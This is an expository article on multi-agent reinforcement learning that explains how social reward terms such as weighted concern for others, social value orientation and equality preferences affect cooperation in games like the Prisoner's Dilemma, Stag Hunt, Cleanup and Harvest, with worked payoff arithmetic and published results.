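# Guilt, empathy and inequity aversion as rewards for cooperation among learning agents

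## Learning agents and social dilemmas

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually learns to collect as much as it can of its own reward, a number that the environment returns after every action. When the agents' interests conflict, this often ends badly for all of them, because they exhaust a shared resource or because none of them does an unrewarded job that everyone's rewards depend on. One family of remedies adds a social term to the reward, which depends on the other agents' outcomes, expectations or treatment. Researchers have modelled such terms on inequity aversion, guilt, empathy, and emotions such as anger and fear. The names come from psychology and economics, but the agent still receives only a number.

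### Reward, policy and return

At each time step an agent gets an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole stretch of play, with later rewards usually counting for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write the long-term payoff of agent *i* as

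V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + … ]

where r_i(t) is the reward at step *t*, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away weighs a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

Learning algorithms differ in how they search for a good policy. Some raise the probability of any action that led to a better return than expected. Others estimate the value of every action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. Both kinds of agent must find a good course of action by trial and error before they can prefer it, so the rewards they receive during early exploration strongly affect what they learn.

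An independent learner trains its own policy from its own experience, with no shared controller. It treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how the others learn. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) call such an agent a naive learner.

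### Two small games

Social dilemmas arise even in games where two players each choose once between two actions. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
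| Hunt stag | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| Hunt hare | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is cooperation and hunting hare is defection. Game theorists label the payoffs in such games with four letters: R for the reward of mutual cooperation, T for the temptation payoff from defecting on a cooperator, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker" payoff of cooperating with a defector.

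A policy is a best response if no other policy would earn more against the partner's policy. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the best response because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

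The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Hunting stag is better if the partner hunts stag (a payoff of 40 against 30), and hunting hare is better if the partner hunts hare (20 against 0). Suppose a player expects its partner to hunt stag with probability *p*. Its average payoff is 40*p* from stag and 30*p* + 20(1 − *p*) from hare, so stag is better only when *p* exceeds 2/3. If two agents begin by choosing at random, with *p* at 1/2, stag gives each an average of 20 and hare gives 25. Each agent then drifts towards hare, which makes stag a worse choice for the other.

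Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed and fear here are properties of the payoffs, so an agent without emotions can face either one. Greed means that defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating would, and fear means that defecting against a defector does. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has both, since defection yields 2 points more than cooperation against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector. The Stag Hunt has no greed, because abandoning a fellow stag hunter loses a player 10 points, but it does have fear, because hunting stag alone yields 20 points less than defecting.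 The same four conditions remain in use; *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) restates them and notes that a game with greed alone is Chicken. A social term that removes the temptation to exploit others may not stop an agent from defecting out of caution.

### Sequential social dilemmas

Cooperating is a single move in a payoff table, but in a fishery it is a way of fishing sustained over a season, and no single action counts as defection. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to model such cases. They start from a Markov game, a game played over many steps in which the next state depends on the present state and everyone's actions. They then define two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. Taking one policy from each set and playing the possible pairings from a given starting state yields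 four long-term payoffs, R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are starting states for which these payoffs satisfy the conditions above.

The sets of cooperative and defecting policies need not cover every policy, because cooperativeness comes in degrees and researchers have to choose the thresholds. In Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, Leibo and colleagues measured how often players fired the beam and classed the less aggressive policies as cooperative. They also found that a factor that encouraged cooperation in Gathering discouraged it in a hunting game called Wolfpack, or the reverse, even though both games reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma when written as a table of four payoffs. This is a reason for caution about such tables, which show what learned policies earn against each other but not how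 hard each policy is to learn.

With more than two players a table becomes unwieldy. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replace it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Take one player out of N and suppose that ℓ of the others cooperate. Let c(ℓ) be what this player earns by cooperating and d(ℓ) what it earns by defecting. The diagram plots both curves against ℓ, and the conditions for a dilemma become:

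1. c(N − 1) > d(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
2. c(N − 1) > c(0): cooperating in company beats cooperating alone.
3. Fear, d(ℓ) > c(ℓ) when few others cooperate; or greed, d(ℓ) > c(ℓ) when many do; or both.

The condition about taking turns is no longer included. With two players, the diagram has only two positions on its horizontal axis, so it is easy to draw. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defection line rises from 1 to 5 and is always above the cooperation line, which rises from 0 to 3. In the Stag Hunt, the hare line rises from 20 to 30 and the stag line from 0 to 40, so they cross. To the right of a crossing like this one, a player gains by joining the cooperators and their number tends to grow, while to the left it tends to shrink, so the diagram shows where the equilibria are.

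Hughes and colleagues could not calculate such curves for complicated games, so they measured them. They trained agents under restrictions that forced them either to cooperate or to free-ride, mixed them in different proportions, and recorded the returns. They also single out intertemporal dilemmas, in which defection is the best policy over any short enough horizon and its harmful effects come later. This delay makes cooperation even harder for agents that learn from experience, which already face bad incentives.

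### Four games and how selfish learners fail in them

The Coin Game is the closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A red player and a blue player move about a small grid (five squares by five in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version) on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. When both players grab everything, half the coins each one takes are the other's colour, so an average coin gives the taker 1 point and removes 1 from the other player. Each player's expected total is then zero, as Foerster and colleagues point out.

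Selfish learners learn to take the coin because the 2-point loss falls on the other player's reward and doesn't reduce their own. In the experiments of Lerer and Peysakhovich, pairs trained selfishly scored about 2 points each per game, while pairs trained to maximise their joint score scored about 68 each. In their tournament, a grabber paired with a cooperator averaged roughly 109, and the cooperator averaged about −56. The approximate payoffs are therefore R = 68, P = 2, T = 109 and S = −56, which make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma with strong greed and even stronger fear.

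*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room, a game about volunteering. N agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent that leaves through the door receives a reward of 10, but the door opens only while M other agents hold the lever, and every move carries a penalty of 1. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best possible total is 9, because the agent at the lever loses 1 and the other gains 10. Independent learners never found this solution. They stayed where they were or went to the closed door, and the group's total reward was negative.

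*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) presents a later version of Escape Room in which each agent can stay where it is, pull the lever for −1, or stand at the door, where everyone present earns 10 if at least half the group is pulling. Five agents can earn up to 17 points between them. Independent learners using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged −0.3, because pulling the lever rewards only other agents. Escape Room fits the formal definition a little awkwardly. If cooperating meant always pulling the lever, universal cooperation would leave everyone at −1, worse off than if nobody had moved. Cooperation here has to mean dividing the roles, and doing so fairly requires taking turns.

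Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone must give up individual reward to supply something everyone can use. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat in an orchard. As waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, the apples grow back more slowly and eventually stop growing. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents start with the river just past that point, so no one can eat until someone cleans it. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent that leaves the orchard to clean gives up apples that the others will eat. The fastest way to a high score is therefore to stay in the orchard while another agent cleans. Even an agent that would gain from cleaning would have difficulty learning to do it, because the resulting apples appear later and in a different place. Mohamed and colleagues measured a total of 248 points per episode with five selfish PPO learners, and 1,530 with one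 social term in the reward.

In Harvest, cooperating means holding back rather than doing a job. The game began as the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples again earn 1 each, and they regrow faster where other apples remain nearby. In the settings of Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance per step of sprouting an apple if three or more are close by, a 0.5 per cent chance if there is one, and no chance if there are none. Once the last apple in a patch is eaten, the patch stays bare until the episode ends.

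In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, an agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups therefore seem to fail because another agent can eat any apple left to seed the patch, rather than because of a general inability to plan ahead. Over the first 900 or so episodes, the groups grew steadily better at finding apples, which led them to overharvest. At the worst point, they exhausted the stock about halfway through each episode and gathered less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random.

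In this original version, an agent could fire a beam that removed another from play for 25 steps. The learners learned to use it against competitors, and the apples recovered because part of the population was always out of action. Selfish learners therefore reached sustainable use through permanent conflict, and their policies were much less sustainable when the beam was disabled. Later versions of Harvest and Cleanup replace the removal with a penalty in which the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. With this penalty, seven selfish learners in the study by Mohamed and colleagues collected 211 points in all, compared with 744 for the most productive group with a social term.

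### What a social term changes

Mohamed and colleagues write the general form as the agent's own reward plus a function of how everyone is doing:

u_i = r_i + F_i(outcomes of all agents)

The first part, r_i, is the material payoff, the reward from the environment. The second is the social term. An agent that learns from u_i plays an effective game, whose payoffs are the material payoffs plus the social terms, instead of the game in the original table. Best responses therefore have to be worked out again for the effective game.

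Suppose, for example, that a social term subtracts 3 points from the payoff for defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

| Effective game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed no longer gives a reason to defect, since 3 now beats 2, but fear still does, since 1 beats 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a kind of Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Cooperating is the better choice when the partner cooperates with a probability above 1/2. The strength of a social term matters as much as its kind. If the term takes off 4 points, the threshold falls to 1/3, though mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If it takes off less than 2, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

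Social terms change the effective game but not the material payoffs. An agent that defects on a cooperator still receives 5, and the cooperator still receives 0. Any judgement of whether a social term helped or harmed an agent must therefore use the material payoffs.

A social term can also help with temporal credit assignment, the problem of linking an outcome to the action that caused it, and this benefit is separate from any effect on equilibria. In an intertemporal dilemma, the harm from defecting may appear hundreds of steps later, so the link is very noisy for a learning algorithm. A term that reacts as soon as one agent pulls ahead delivers its penalty while the action responsible is still recent. Hughes and colleagues, who compare it to an early warning system, found that its benefit disappeared when they delayed it. This is fairly direct evidence that the benefit depends partly on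 timing, although an agent that cooperates for this reason may look just like one that cooperates because its incentives have changed.

Other methods also change rewards and are easily confused with this one. Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999, speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns every state *s* a potential Φ(s), a rough score for how promising it is, and gives the agent an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from *s* to *s′*. When these extra rewards are discounted and summed over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only −Φ at the starting state, provided the potential is zero when the episode ends. Since no policy can change where the agent started, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

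The same holds for each agent in a group while the others' policies are fixed, so the equilibria don't change either. In Cleanup, the potential could be the cleanliness of the river. Agents would get an immediate bonus whenever the water improved and lose it as the water became dirty again, which might help them discover what cleaning does. Free-riding would remain exactly as rewarding relative to cleaning as before, which is what social terms are meant to change.

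At the other extreme, a designer can give every agent the sum of all rewards, which removes the conflict of interest. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their cooperative Coin Game pairs this way, and it worked well with two players, but it scales poorly. An agent in a large group is rewarded when others do something useful, regardless of its own actions, so it may learn that idling is as good as anything else. This lazy-agent problem worsens as the group grows and the false signals multiply. Hughes and colleagues add that the group's total reward may not be available outside a simulation, for privacy or other reasons, and that agents trained on a shared reward become fitted to the particular partners they trained with. A team reward also builds in the cooperation that researchers studying how individuals come to cooperate are trying to explain.

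Agents can also learn to reward each other. In the method of Yang and colleagues, each agent gives up some of its own payoff to reward others and so change what they learn to do. The giver still cares only about its own material payoff, whereas a social term is part of the receiver's own reward function, so no other agent has to provide it.

### Three tests of stable cooperation

When a training run ends in cooperation, at least three further conditions must hold before that cooperation can be called stable. The literature often establishes only one of them.

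Cooperation should be an equilibrium of the effective game, meaning that no agent could raise its own effective return by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. In a small game, one can check this with arithmetic, as above. A larger game like Harvest has too many policies to list, so researchers can only train a new agent against the old ones and see whether it finds a policy with a higher effective return.

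Learners should also reach cooperation from ordinary starting points, which they may not do even when cooperation is an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, a pair that begins at random moves away from the better of the two equilibria. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a starker example. When the same two players meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, selfish agents can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, for instance by playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on such a game fifty times, with payoffs per round of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost never finding any of the many cooperative equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich likewise show that always defecting can attract learners more strongly than the equilibria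 that sustain cooperation, even in the simplest version of the repeated game.

Cooperation should also last when partners change. Agents trained together may have adapted to one another so closely that their cooperation fails with a newcomer or a selfish agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents on their joint score in the Coin Game, and the pairs learned to cooperate, which is an equilibrium when both players maximise the same sum. But against a partner that grabbed every coin, these cooperators did about 58 points worse than an agent that also grabbed every coin would have done, and a new selfish learner trained against a fixed cooperator learned to exploit it.

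Such an agent is exploitable because its social term lets another agent gain at its material expense when a different policy would have protected it. The made-up term in the Prisoner's Dilemma above avoids this defect because it leaves fear in place, so an agent that expects a defector still defects. The two tests are in tension because a term strong enough to remove fear as well would make cooperation easier to reach but would also leave the agent cooperating with anybody.

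### Measuring the outcome

It takes more than one number to describe how a group has fared. Perolat and colleagues proposed several measures for the commons game, and most later work uses some version of them. Here R_i is the material return of agent *i* over an episode, and N is the number of agents.

Collective return is the sum of all R_i. Some papers, including Perolat et al. and Hughes et al., divide it by episode length, so returns from different studies are not always comparable.

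Equality derives from the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual index of inequality:

E = 1 − ( Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| ) / ( 2N · Σ_i R_i )

The equality measure equals 1 when all returns are the same. It equals 1/N when one agent takes everything, which is 0.2 in a group of five. The formula gives sensible values only if no returns are negative, which is an awkward restriction in games with fines.

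Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their positive rewards. In Harvest, a low value means the group ate early and then had nothing. The selfish learners in Mohamed and colleagues' study ate their apples at step 46 on average, in 1,000-step episodes.

Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the returns, and rewards both a large total and an even split. Mohamed and colleagues compute it as

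NW = exp( (1/N) · Σ_i log(1 + max(R_i + c, 0)) ) − 1

where *c* is 5 in Escape Room, to cope with slightly negative returns, and 0 in the other games. Each R_i is here an average over many episodes, so that agents who take turns at a costly job score better than a group in which the same one always does it. If five agents earn 100 each, Nash welfare is 100. If four earn 125 and the fifth earns nothing, the total is the same and Nash welfare drops to about 47.

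Applied to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with *c* = 0, the measures already disagree:

| Outcome | Collective return | Equality | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One defects on a cooperator | 5 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An equality measure gives the same score whether all agents do equally well or equally badly, and collective return scores exploitation nearly as high as cooperation. These problems also appear in larger games. In Harvest, the group with a social term in its reward collected 744 points and had a Nash welfare of 26.5, while the selfish learners collected 211 points, split almost evenly, and had a Nash welfare of 30.1.

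## Giving weight to other agents' returns

The simplest social term turns an agent's objective into a weighted average of two material returns, its own and its partner's:

u_i = (1 − w)·R_i + w·R_j

Here *w* is the social weight. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1 ignores its own return. At w = 1/2 the agent maximises half the sum of the two returns, so it makes the same choices as it would under a shared team reward. With more than two agents, R_j is usually the average return of the others.

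### Thresholds in the two small games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weighting leaves mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1, because both players receive the same amount and averaging changes nothing. Only the unequal outcomes move. The row player's effective payoffs become:

| Effective game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5w |
| Defect | 5 − 5w | 1 |

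Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5*w* exceeds 1, so when *w* is above 0.2. Against a cooperator, it is better when 5 − 5*w* is below 3, so when *w* is above 0.4. Whatever its partner does, an agent therefore does best to defect if *w* is below 0.2 and to cooperate if *w* is above 0.4.

When w is between 0.2 and 0.4, the game is one of Chicken, in which each player prefers to do the opposite of the other. At w = 0.3, defecting against a cooperator yields a weighted reward of 3.5, compared with 3 for cooperating, while cooperating with a defector yields 1.5, compared with 1 for defecting. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one player cooperates and receives a material payoff of 0, while the other defects and receives 5. Two agents with the same concern for each other can therefore end up with one serving the other. In larger games, weighted concern can likewise split a group into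 agents that eat and agents that clean.

In terms of the four standard payoffs, greed disappears when *w* exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), and fear disappears when *w* exceeds (P − S)/(T − S). In this Prisoner's Dilemma, fear disappears at a lower weight than greed, so a weight large enough to stop an agent from exploiting cooperators also makes it cooperate with defectors, and a selfish partner can exploit it. The made-up penalty in the previous section removed only greed. Which disappears first depends on the payoffs. With the approximate Coin Game payoffs given earlier, greed disappears at a weight of about 0.25 and fear at about 0.35.

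In the Stag Hunt, agents have no greed to remove. Hunting stag beside a hare hunter pays the agent 0 and its partner 30, so it is worth 30*w*, while hunting hare is worth 20. The agent therefore does better by hunting stag only when *w* exceeds 2/3. In doing so it gives up 20 points so that its partner can gain 10, and the total falls from 40 to 30. Hunting hare together remains an equilibrium even under a full team reward, at *w* = 1/2.

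A much smaller weight can still change what agents learn. A selfish agent does better by hunting stag only if the other agent hunts stag with probability above 2/3. Giving weight *w* to the other agent's return lowers this threshold to 2/3 − *w*. Two agents that begin by choosing stag or hare with equal probability therefore move towards stag if *w* exceeds 1/6, even though hunting hare together is still an equilibrium.

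### One prosocial learner and one selfish learner

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved the general version of this result for any two-player game with the structure of a Stag Hunt. Raising either player's social weight enlarges the better equilibrium's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting beliefs from which learners end up there. Once one player's weight passes a threshold below 1, which is 2/3 in the game above, learning can end only at the better equilibrium, because that player always hunts stag and a selfish partner that learns this does best by hunting stag too.

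The first experiments used a small table of payoffs: 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging safely, and −g for hunting alone. In this game only a completely selfless agent would be content to hunt alone, so a moderate weight can help only by enlarging the basin of attraction for hunting together. With g = 4, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 5/6. For an agent with w = 1/2, the threshold is 5/12. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained each pair for 2,000 rounds, made the agents act at random 5 per cent of the time to explore, and averaged over 100 repetitions. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging, especially when g was large. Pairs hunted together more often when one or both agents had a social weight.

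A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's material payoff may therefore do better by making it prosocial. This depends on the game and on whether the partner can learn. In the earlier Stag Hunt, an agent with w above 2/3 would keep getting 0 instead of 20 against a partner that always hunts hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner learns to defect against a reliable cooperator, so one agent's concern for the other does not lead the other to cooperate.

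The effect also varied among games played over many steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of neural-network agents on a five-by-five grid in several such games, two of which are especially informative about a single prosocial agent:

- In their Harvest, which is unrelated to the commons game of that name, a plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it young and 2 points to both players if someone picks it ripe. A single prosocial agent helped. Agents moving at random often come across ripe plants, and once one agent waits for plants to ripen, its partner easily learns to wait as well.
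- In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent, gores an agent that meets it alone, and yields 5 points to each if both step on it together. A single prosocial agent helped little. During early exploration the agent being chased usually met the stag alone, so it learned to keep away before it had any chance to discover the benefit of hunting together.

The two games have similar equilibria, but they differed in how often agents reached the better one through random behaviour. In larger groups, making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would coordinate when all the others played only with that agent, but it had little effect when everyone played with everyone. In a weak-link game, where the group's output depends on whoever makes the least effort, coordination remained poor even when all the agents were prosocial.

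Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly kept *w* at or below 1/2, because at those values an agent will sacrifice its own payoff only if the total rises. They also warn that a social weight can slow learning, because it adds some of the noise of a team reward.

### How much weight larger games require

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the corresponding thresholds in Harvest and Cleanup in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. In their scheme, each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so *s* is 1 − w. The self-interest level of a game is the largest *s* at which everyone still prefers to cooperate. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it would be 0.6. Their earlier paper, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), calculated this level for small games and found 3/4 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with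 different payoffs. It also noted that the level stays the same if a constant is added to all payoffs or if they are all multiplied by the same positive number.

Since nobody can calculate the level for a game like Harvest, Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They first trained selfish agents, starting with one and adding more until there were seven. In Harvest, groups of up to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but larger groups ate them all. They then lowered *s* step by step and continued training the same agents. This is a demanding test because the agents had to unlearn selfish habits.

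In Harvest, the average collective reward was 208 at s = 0.46 and 295 at s = 0.33, then jumped to 540 at s = 0.29. In Cleanup, it climbed more gradually and peaked at s = 0.25. The estimated levels were between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup, or social weights of roughly 0.7. Because that weight is spread over six other agents, an agent at the best setting in Harvest still counted one of its own apples two and a half times as heavily as an apple eaten by any one of the others, and in Cleanup twice as heavily.

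When Willis and colleagues trained new agents without the selfish stage, those at the estimated level did best in both games, and a team reward (s = 1/7 for seven agents) did no better. The researchers suggest that an agent learns more easily which of its actions matter when it keeps more of its own reward. New agents trained slightly above the level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, so the threshold is best read as the weight needed to escape selfish habits, not the minimum for any cooperation.

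In one Cleanup group, an agent became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. Under reward exchange, it receives a share of the reward the others get from eating apples. If the same weights were used only in its objective, it would learn the same behaviour, but its material return would be zero.

### Social value orientation as a pair of weights

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. They often express it as an angle, with the person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. At 0° the person values only their own gain, at 90° only the other's gain, and at 45° both equally. Negative angles are competitive, since they favour the other's loss.

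McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, turned the angle into a reward with the formula

U_i = r_i·cos θ + r̄·sin θ

where r̄ is the average reward of the other agents. This is the linear weighting again, in different units. Dividing by cos θ + sin θ, which affects the size of the rewards but not their ranking, gives a social weight of sin θ/(cos θ + sin θ). An angle of 45° is w = 1/2. The Prisoner's Dilemma thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 become about 14° and 34°, and the Stag Hunt's 2/3 becomes about 63°.

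In the Coin Game, agents trained at 0° failed as earlier selfish learners had. Agents trained at 45° learned more slowly and picked up fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their collective return rose markedly. The researchers then had 101 people play with these agents, including versions that often acted at random. On a five-point scale, participants rated the 45° agents much warmer than the 0° agents, with averages of 2.52 and 0.75, but slightly less competent.

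### Social value orientation as a target

The earlier version works quite differently. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle and penalised it whenever the actual division of rewards departed from the target:

U_i = r_i − k·|θ_target − θ_actual|, with θ_actual = arctan(r̄ / r_i)

The number *k* sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the agents computed the angle from smoothed rewards, because they rarely ate an apple at the same time.

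The angle depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so it is 45° whether an agent and its partner each earn 100 or each earn 1. An agent with a target of 45° therefore incurs no penalty when everyone's rewards are equally low, and only the selfish part of its objective, r_i, gives it a reason to prefer higher rewards.

The consequences are easy to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *x* be the penalty for being 45° off target. Two agents with a target of 45° then face these effective payoffs:

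| Target of 45° | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −x |
| Defect | 5 − x | 1 |

Once *x* exceeds 2, the agent no longer gains by exploiting a cooperator. But fear grows with *x*, because being exploited is also unequal and incurs the same penalty. Mutual defection is an equilibrium however large *x* is. If the partner chooses at random, cooperating averages (3 − x)/2 and defecting averages (6 − x)/2, so defecting is better by 1.5 points whatever the value of *x*. A pair that starts at random drifts towards mutual defection, whereas under the linear form at the same 45° both agents would cooperate unconditionally. However, the target form doesn't produce an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector.

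With a target of 90°, however, the agent is not penalized when others gain and it gets nothing, so in this game cooperation becomes its best choice against either action once *x* exceeds 2.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues used the target form to test whether it helps for agents to differ in their concern for others. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. They used 12 uniform and 80 mixed populations for each game.

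| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
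| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, when every agent had a 45° target, the agents came close to being equally poor, with a collective return of 1.1 among five agents over 1,000 steps. In HarvestPatch, the same target gave the most equal division of all, but only slightly more food than selfishness did.

The uniform 90° populations produced far more reward, but a few agents received most of it. Every agent preferred to see the others rewarded, but someone had to eat the apples for there to be any reward, and a small number of agents specialised in doing so. Collective return does not show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median return, which was higher in mixed populations (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

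They take this as evidence for diversity, but their design can't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average level of concern. The most successful mixed populations averaged 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. At an average of 45°, mixed populations did only slightly better than uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and both failed in Cleanup. The researchers found that a wider spread of targets made a high average modestly more beneficial in HarvestPatch, but they found no such effect in Cleanup. They also chose the penalty strengths, 0.2 and 0.1, by testing uniform 90° populations, and those strengths may not have suited the 45° agents.

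There is more direct evidence that a higher target changes behaviour. McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes using one successful mixed population from each game. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while apples were still in sight. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they kept further away from other agents, which stopped several of them from stripping the same patch together.

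Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used mixed populations as training partners for a selfish learner. They applied the cosine and sine weights at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in grid versions of three small games. In the Stag Hunt, a learner trained with selfish partners always defected. A learner trained with the mixed group met both cooperators and defectors, and learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had the payoffs used here, the learner trained with the mixed group learned only to defect. All four angles lie outside the range between 14° and 34°, so the thresholds predict that each partner will either always cooperate or always defect, as the trained partners did.

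### Adding a preference for equality

A weighted sum takes no account of how a total is divided. If w = 1/2, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 to the agent, and returns of 4 and 4 are worth only 4. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replaced the sum with a function that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. For two agents, it is

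u_i = ( (1 − w)·R_i^ρ + w·R_j^ρ )^(1/ρ)

The weight *w* does the same job as before, and the new number ρ, which can be anything up to 1, controls how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 the exponents disappear and the formula is the plain weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller return counts for more, until for very large negative values the result is simply the smaller of the two returns. With w = 1/2, the two divisions compare as follows:

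| ρ | Returns of 9 and 1 | Returns of 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4 |
| approaching −∞ (smallest return) | 1 | 4 |

In Wei and colleagues' formula, ρ = 1 is the setting that ignores inequality, although they describe it as ρ = 0. Because the formula doesn't work for negative returns, they apply it separately to gains and losses and subtract one result from the other. As a side effect, the preference for equality reverses when both agents are losing. With ρ below 1 and equal weights, losses of 9 and 1 count as less bad than losses of 5 and 5.

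In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with this function and the values that Wei and colleagues chose for Cleanup (*w* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2), defecting on a cooperator is worth 0.01 against 3 for cooperating, so greed is gone. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0.84 against 1 for defecting, so a little fear remains. The agent therefore cooperates if it expects cooperation with a probability above about 5 per cent and otherwise defects, whereas with the plain weighted sum at the same *w* it would cooperate with anybody.

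The agents apply the function to returns from the present step onwards, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared smoothed past rewards. Using these returns avoids the problem that agents receive rewards at different times, and it means that an agent evaluates an action by how rewards are divided afterwards. Each agent must still know what the others receive.

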